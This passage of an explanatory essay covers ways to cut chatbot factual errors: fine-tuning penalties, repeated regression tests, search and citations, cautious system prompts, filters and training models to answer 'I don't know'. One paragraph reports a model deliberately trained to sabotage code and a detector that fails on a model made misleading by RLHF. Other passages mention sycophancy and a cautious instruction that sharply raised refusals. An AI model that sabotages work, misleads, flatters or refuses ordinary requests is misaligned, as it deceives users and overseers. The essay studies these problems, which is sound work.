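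*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* describes two ways to limit the damage. Self-distillation penalises the model during training when its output probabilities drift from their earlier values, much as the penalty in RLHF does. This let the model learn new facts while keeping more of its old ones. The other method keeps some groups of parameters fixed during training. The model still learns the task and keeps its old facts, but doesn't learn new ones. That is a drawback if the company wants to correct dates, but it may be an advantage if raters have rewritten answers only for tone.

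Companies can check whether a model change has undone a correction by keeping the questions that caused trouble and asking them again after each change. Anthropic did this for sycophancy by having new models continue conversations that had gone wrong with earlier ones. Kalai and colleagues note that one test is enough to deal with a simple habit, such as overusing "Certainly" at the start of answers, because dropping the word doesn't lower the model's scores on anything else.

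Asking each question once isn't enough, because a chatbot's answers vary. Suppose later training reduces the accuracy of a corrected answer from 95% to 80%. Asking once would miss the change 80% of the time. If the company asks ten times and requires at least nine right answers, it detects the drop 62% of the time and raises a false alarm 9% of the time when accuracy is still 95%. The published tests mostly concern broad habits such as flattery, so it is hard to tell whether companies test a single corrected date this thoroughly.

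### Search, instructions and "I don't know"

For facts, the main alternative to more feedback is to let the chatbot search for them. BlenderBot 1, which couldn't search the internet, gave good answers 24.8% of the time in Xu and colleagues' tests. BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, which could search, did 8.4 and 24.5 percentage points better before they received any feedback. Training SeeKeR on ratings added only 6.2 points. The comparison isn't exact, because the chatbots also differed in how they were trained before the feedback.

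Feedback still helps when a chatbot can search. When workers corrected individual steps, including the search queries, the share of SeeKeR's answers harmed by a bad query fell from 11.9% to 8.6%, compared with 10.9% when workers only gave good-or-bad ratings. With better queries, a chatbot can also find facts that no rater has looked up.

Citations make the rater's work easier, too. A rater needed to know some history to catch Bard's mistake about the telescope. With a cited page, the rater only has to check whether the page supports the sentence. Bing's testers liked its citations for this reason. Microsoft planned to send the model four times as much source material for direct factual questions, such as those about figures in financial reports.

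Kalai and colleagues point out that search doesn't remove a model's incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful. Search also doesn't help much with reasoning errors. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in ten separate trials. The correct answer is one, and finding it doesn't require a web search.

An instruction in the system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour within minutes. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, an instruction to be cautious reduced the share of answers with factual errors from 20.3% to 12.5% by the researchers' count, though the sample was so small that this could be chance. The instruction also led to many more refusals, and crowdworkers gave the cautious answers the lowest quality scores. Training on more ratings from the same people would probably have removed the caution.

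Filters suit rare questions and misuse, because they can check an answer whatever prompt produced it. Google's system checked Bard's drafts this way, but the published descriptions don't include how many bad answers it stopped. A filter also has to recognise the fault. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that checks the model's internal calculations for signs of a bad answer. It separated good programs from bad ones almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than chance on the model that had become misleading through RLHF.

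Finally, a company can train the model to say when it has no answer. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The results look very different under the two kinds of scoring:

| | Trained on the true answers | Trained to say "I don't know" |
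|---|---|---|
| Right | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Wrong | 57.0% | 22.4% |
| No answer | 0% | 41.3% |
| Score per 100 questions, no penalty for mistakes | 43.0 | 36.3 |
| Score per 100 questions, one point off for each mistake | −14.0 | 13.9 |

The second model gave less than half as many wrong answers as the first, but also fewer right ones. Its accuracy was still 61.8% after 50 passes, while the first model's fell. This approach is probably better than putting the same effort into more ratings, but the researchers didn't compare the two.

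Raters can't easily write such examples, because they would have to know which facts the model lacks. The company has to test the model with questions first, as Gekhman and colleagues did. It also has to repeat the test for each new model, because an "I don't know" that was right for the old model may train the new one to say the same about a question it could have answered.
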